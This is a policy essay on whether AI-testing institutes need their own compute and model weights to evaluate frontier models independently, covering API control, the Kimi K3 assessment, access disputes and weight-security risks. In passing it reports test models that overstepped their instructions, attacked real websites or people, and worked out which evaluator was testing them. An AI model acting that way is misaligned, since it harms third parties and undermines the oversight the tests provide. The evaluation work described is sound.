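Mixed hardware takes more staff time. Sonar crews and technicians sometimes had to know several generations of equipment, and in 2008 DOT&E listed training and documentation among the reasons it judged the system unsuitable. The $620,000 left over in the plan would pay for less than two years of one engineer's time, at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee. The evaluator can limit the extra work by never spreading one copy of a model across different types of chip, and by moving the oldest servers to simple work such as grading. The Navy installed spare modules already powered up, so that crews could switch to one without opening the cabinet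 and leave the repair to contractors after the voyage. An evaluator with a spare server and a maintenance contract could do much the same. If mixed hardware still takes too much work, the evaluator can buy every two years, as the Navy came to do with software.

Security approval may be harder to speed up. A new type of chip brings new firmware and software, so a classified system may need a new review each time. The sonar programme had a similar problem because the Pentagon's reviews of military requirements could not keep up with its yearly versions. The reviewers and the programme agreed on one review a year, timed to match each version. An evaluator could ask its security officials for the same arrangement and have them approve a standard server design with a short list of permitted chips. The old machines keep running during the review, so a delay holds back new capacity but does not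 stop testing. The rented reserve also needs approval, and changing cloud companies may mean restarting the approval process.

The remaining objection is that new machines could themselves change the test results. If a new model scores higher on new machines, the evaluator has to know that the machines did not cause the difference. Chips can round numbers differently, and over thousands of steps a small difference can lead an agent to take different actions. The Navy dealt with a similar problem by playing the same recordings through old and new versions of its sonar. In 2018 it used 20 fleet operators for one such comparison, and DOT&E recommended continuing the practice alongside tests at sea.

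An evaluator can check whether old and new machines give the same results by keeping one open-weight model and a fixed set of tasks and running them on both. If the model succeeds about half the time, comparing success rates over 780 attempts on each set of machines can reliably reveal only differences of around 5 percentage points or more. With 3,000 attempts on each, the threshold falls to about 2.5 points. Staff can catch much smaller differences by giving both sets of machines the same text and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token.

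The evaluator should also avoid changing its chips and its test software at the same time. The Navy staggers its hardware and software updates, which makes it easier to trace a problem to one or the other. The evaluator should finish the comparison before it counts the new machines as capacity, because testing a major release will always seem more urgent than checking equipment. Other demands on the Navy's submarines repeatedly took priority over its sonar tests.

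## Whether owning compute makes a test independent

By its fourth year, the staged plan gives an evaluator 72 accelerators and a rented reserve. With these, the evaluator can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, but not a closed model whose weights the developer keeps. Owning compute therefore makes an evaluator much more independent only when it also has the weights, and even then it depends on the developer for some things.

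### What the developer controls

When a developer serves a closed model through an API, it chooses which version the evaluator tests. It could update the model during the test, or later release a different version. The evaluator can look for changes by repeating a fixed set of tasks at the start and end of the test. Small changes are hard to spot without the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which a developer may not provide.

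The developer also sets the speed, the number of simultaneous requests and whether the misuse filters stay on. AISI's exemption from those filters depends on its trusted-partner status, which developers could withdraw.

Every question passes through the developer's servers. The developer could read the questions, train its next model on them, or learn from them what a government is worried about. This matters more for public bodies than for other evaluators because public bodies can build national security information into their tests, as AISI argued in 2024. A contract can forbid the developer to keep logs, but the evaluator can't easily check that it complies. Leaving the evaluator's name out of the test may not hide its identity. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of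 its research. Anyone who read that agent's transcript would have learned the same things.

A developer can also simply end the evaluator's access.

| What the developer controls | With the evaluator's own compute but no weights | With its own compute and the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | No change | Stays the same throughout the test, but may differ from the version on sale |
| Speed and usage limits | No change for the model, though grading may be faster | The evaluator's hardware sets the limits |
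| Safeguards | No change | No outside filters, but the model may still refuse requests |
| Sight of the questions | Answer keys and grading stay private, questions do not | Everything can stay private |
| Continued access | No change | The evaluator can keep testing this model, but has no claim on the next one |

An evaluator that has the weights still lacks part of the product. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish a model from a system, which adds an interface, data pipelines and safety filters. Their report is for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. To find out whether a developer's filters work, an evaluator has to test them on the developer's service. UK AISI also tests the monitors that AI companies use internally, which it could hardly do on a supercomputer in Bristol.

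Conversely, an evaluator can study a model closely without owning any accelerators. Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access. "Black-box" access means sending text and reading the replies. "Grey-box" access may add word probabilities, or let the evaluator train the model further on its own data. "White-box" access includes the weights and the model's internal activity. A developer could offer any of these on its own machines, but the evaluator would have to trust the developer's tools to show accurately what is happening inside the model.

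### Where Kimi K3 ran

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows what difference the weights make. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights.

The assessment does not name the machines that ran the model. In mid-July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* said the institute would test K3 "once its weights are publicly released", so AISI probably did not have the weights yet. The model therefore almost certainly ran on someone else's servers, most likely Moonshot's, though another company with early access to the weights could have hosted it.

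This arrangement limited the test. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber evaluations because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They estimated the model's overall cyber ability from a single public benchmark of 41 tasks, ExploitBench, while other models' estimates drew on many more tasks, so the estimate for K3 is less certain. One possible reason for running fewer evaluations is that neither government wanted to send its private questions to servers it did not control. But the institutes did run The Last Ones, UK AISI's own simulated network, so the service may instead have been too slow or too restricted for the full set.

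The main conclusion is probably still right, because the gap was large. In The Last Ones, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Developers had disabled the outside safeguards on the closed American models for the comparison. K3 kept whatever safeguards its host applied, but these did not stop it from attempting the tasks, so refusals probably don't explain the gap.

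If the institutes had waited four days, they could have run K3 wherever they liked. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), the weights of this 2.8-trillion-parameter model take up 1.56 TB, which fits on one server with eight B300 accelerators. But by then anyone else could have downloaded the weights too. The institutes gave up some control over the test so they could warn defenders before the release.

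The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent project, compared Moonshot's filtered service with the official weights on another company's machines. The model's step-by-step reasoning was on in one set-up and off in the other, so differences in the results could come from the reasoning setting, the filter or the host. To isolate the host's effect, an evaluator has to keep everything else the same.

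Before K3, AISI tested two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, without using their developers' services. The weights were public, so AISI could choose the host, and neither developer could change its model or see the questions. AISI therefore did not need to own the machines for the tests to be independent. It estimated that a 100-million-token attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' prices.

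Tests like these cover models that are behind the best. AISI found that the two models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated them, because it did not tune its set-up to either model. An evaluator with full control can still get a less accurate result than a developer that knows how to get the most out of its own model.

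### Access to closed models

UK AISI lost early access to some American models in September 2026 even though it has far more computing power than its American counterpart. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

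Isambard-AI could not help with any of this. Once a model is on sale, the institute can buy access like any other customer, but by then its findings can't affect the release, and the misuse filters may be on.

The White House dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan also warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last.

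UK AISI can reduce this risk by working with several developers. It has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so one company's refusal would not stop all its work. But all four are under US jurisdiction or US-owned, and the US government could make a request of them all at once.

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are also voluntary. They allow testing in classified environments, but whether this gives CAISI more control than an API depends on who runs the environment. Google and Microsoft both sell classified cloud services to the Pentagon, so a test of one of their models could take place on a classified network and still use the developer's own hardware, maintained by the developer's security-cleared staff. xAI is not one of those cloud suppliers, so its model might have to run on another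 company's machines or the government's. A test's independence depends on who administers the servers, who can read the logs and who holds the weights, and none of these terms is public.

Some outside assessors now work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, much the same access as its employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and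 ask for delays.

These assessors presumably do most of their work on the companies' machines, yet they may learn things that an outside evaluator with its own cluster would miss, such as how staff respond when a test goes badly. Their independence depends mainly on their right to publish. A narrow redaction may protect a trade secret without changing the conclusion. A delay is more serious, because a warning published a month after a model's release comes too late to affect it. The companies also chose the assessors and could decline to renew the agreements.

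| Case | Where the model runs | Who can cut off access | Who can hold back results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, UK AISI | Hosts other than the developers | No developer, once the weights are public | British government |
| Kimi K3 before its weights were public | Probably Moonshot's servers | The host | Either government, but only for its own publication |
| Closed models, UK AISI | Developers' servers | The developer, possibly at Washington's request | British government |
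| CAISI's May 2026 agreements | Not public, but may include classified systems | The developer | US government |
| METR at Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic's systems | Anthropic | Anthropic, through narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Presumably OpenAI's systems | OpenAI | OpenAI, through redactions and requests for delay |

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission doesn't have to rely on developers' goodwill because, since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

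Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording mentions neither weights nor compute. A lawyer for the Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" covers a copy of the weights if an API can't settle the question, but a developer would very likely contest this. The article also does not oblige the developer to supply accelerators for the Commission's own use. In practice, a model tested through an API runs on the developer's compute, and the developer keeps most of its control.

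The power is also weaker before release, when evaluators most want to test. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the EU market.

Developers that signed the EU's code of practice went further. According to Hurel and colleagues, they committed to giving independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. "Resources" could well include compute. But the code does not define what access is appropriate, so developers and evaluators can easily disagree about how much is enough.

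The AI Office therefore has a stronger legal claim on a model than UK AISI does, but less access to public supercomputers.

### The case against handing over weights

Developers have good reason to keep the weights of closed models to themselves, since they could not withdraw a stolen copy. Hurel and colleagues name foreign states and competitors as the most likely thieves. Leaks can also happen without an attack on the evaluator. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

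The LLaMA case is weak evidence about a secure government site, because Meta had sent the model to outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying data, software and model. The RUSI report is limited too, because it draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts and excludes government regulators. Google, which has an interest in keeping its own weights private, also supported the project. A national security agency can probably guard weights better than a small research company can, but it's also a more tempting target for foreign spies.

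API access carries risks as well. A competitor can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, as OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have done. An intruder can steal an evaluator's login or use an account left open after a test. These risks are easier to contain, because the developer can shut the account and limit how much output anyone can collect.

Recent accidents show that evaluators do not always control their own test environments. In the summer, the AI Security Institute's agents acted against real people. Several teams at the institute then worked on its security and test design, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October they had finished only the first phase. According to OpenAI, the company Irregular mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and a model attacked a real website. Irregular paused the tests.

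Neither incident involved stolen weights, but a developer could reasonably ask why it should trust the same organisations with its most valuable files. The evaluators could reply that a model is easier to seal off on their own machines, where it can run with no outside connection, while a test through an API needs a connection to the developer. Cutting off internet access would make the test less realistic, since UK AISI had given its agents that access to match what a human attacker could use.

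An evaluator that needs an outside connection can slow theft by capping outgoing traffic. At 1 megabit a second, copying K3's 1.56 TB of weights would take 144 days, far longer than a 30-day window. The model's written output in the 39-billion-token test is about 1.6 GB, which could be sent in under four hours. The cap would not stop an insider from walking out with a disk, so the evaluator would still need guards, vetted staff and locked rooms.

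Those precautions are expensive, and every government that hosts weights has to pay for them. The risk also grows with the number of sites. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as well as Britain and the United States. If all of these except China's held a developer's weights, and each had a 1% chance a year of losing them, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be almost 8%. Developers already keep copies in several of their own data centres, so one more well-guarded site would add only a little risk, but eight sites with uneven security would add much more.

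These arguments are strongest against giving evaluators the weights for every test. They are weaker when an evaluator needs the weights for a particular purpose, such as further training that the developer won't allow on its own systems, and deletes them afterwards.

### Independence from the government

A public evaluator can also come under pressure from its own government. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI reported informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could be right, since an office that pays more attention to the centre's work also has more reason to care what it publishes.

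More accelerators would not lead CAISI to resume publishing its research. They might even make the centre more dependent on the administration, because a cluster needs money every year for power, repairs and replacements, and the administration decides whether to request it.

Transformer dated the ban on the centre's publishing to June, yet NIST published the Kimi K3 assessment in July. The ban may have covered only American models, or the joint work with Britain may have been an exception. If officials allow reports about Chinese models but block those about American ones, readers get a distorted picture even if every published result is accurate.

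Britain offers some evidence that an evaluator can criticise developers while depending on their servers. On 28 September, during the dispute over early access, UK AISI published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October, after the White House had reversed its request, the institute published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in the summer tests. Nobody outside the institute can tell what it chose not to publish, and it sits inside a department that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Still, the timing of these publications suggests it was not afraid of losing access.

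Testing jointly with another country gives some protection, because each government has its own copy of the results and neither can easily suppress them alone. This works only if the agreement lets each partner publish without the other's consent. A law could protect CAISI more directly by setting a deadline for publishing its results, with a classified annex for dangerous details, and by giving its director a fixed term.

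### Middle courses

An evaluator can get much of the benefit of owning a cluster by renting machines under its own account. It controls the software and logs, and the developer sees only what the evaluator shares. The evaluator doesn't need permission to run models with public weights this way, but the developer of a closed model has to agree to put the weights on the rented machines. That is easier if the cloud company already hosts them. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, although an unreleased version may not be there yet.

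The evaluator should check who owns the cloud it rents, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Renting from an investor is still better than using the developer's API, because a cloud company that spied on a government customer would put a much larger business at risk. But testing Google's own model on Google's cloud adds little independence unless sealed hardware keeps Google's staff from seeing what runs on it, as with the secure enclave that OpenMined tried with GPT-2.

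Developers could also pay for the compute without controlling it, through a fee paid into a public fund. This would work better than free credits on a developer's own API. With credits, the developer would still run the model and could stop them at any time. The Institute for Progress budgets $6 million a year for compute at an equipped CAISI. Split equally among five developers, that would be $1.2 million each a year, about the price of 40 accelerators.

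Similarly, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American banks, pays for its examiners mainly from fees on the banks they examine. Fees can also make a regulator too lenient. Critics of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress abolished after the 2008 financial crisis, argued that it went easy on lenders because they could move to another regulator and take their fees with them. A fee for AI testing would therefore have to be compulsory and follow a fixed formula, so that a developer could not pay less after a bad result or choose a more lenient evaluator. Such a fee would need a new law in the United States.

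For most tests of closed models, better contract terms would probably help evaluators more than extra accelerators. An evaluator could ask the developer to keep one version of the model unchanged during the test, guarantee a number of simultaneous requests, delete the questions afterwards and give notice before ending access. It could also insist on the right to publish without the developer's approval, except for redactions to protect security and trade secrets. Some of these terms are easy to check. The evaluator will notice if its requests slow down, and it can repeat part of the test on the public version after release and compare the results. A mismatch may be due to a legitimate update, so the contract should also require the developer to disclose what it changed.

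The evaluator can't check whether the developer has deleted the questions. But it can keep its most sensitive questions off the API and run them only on machines it controls, which is a good reason to own or rent a small secure cluster even if most tests run elsewhere. A few dozen accelerators would be enough to run a short set of secret questions on one model, if the developer agreed to lend the weights.
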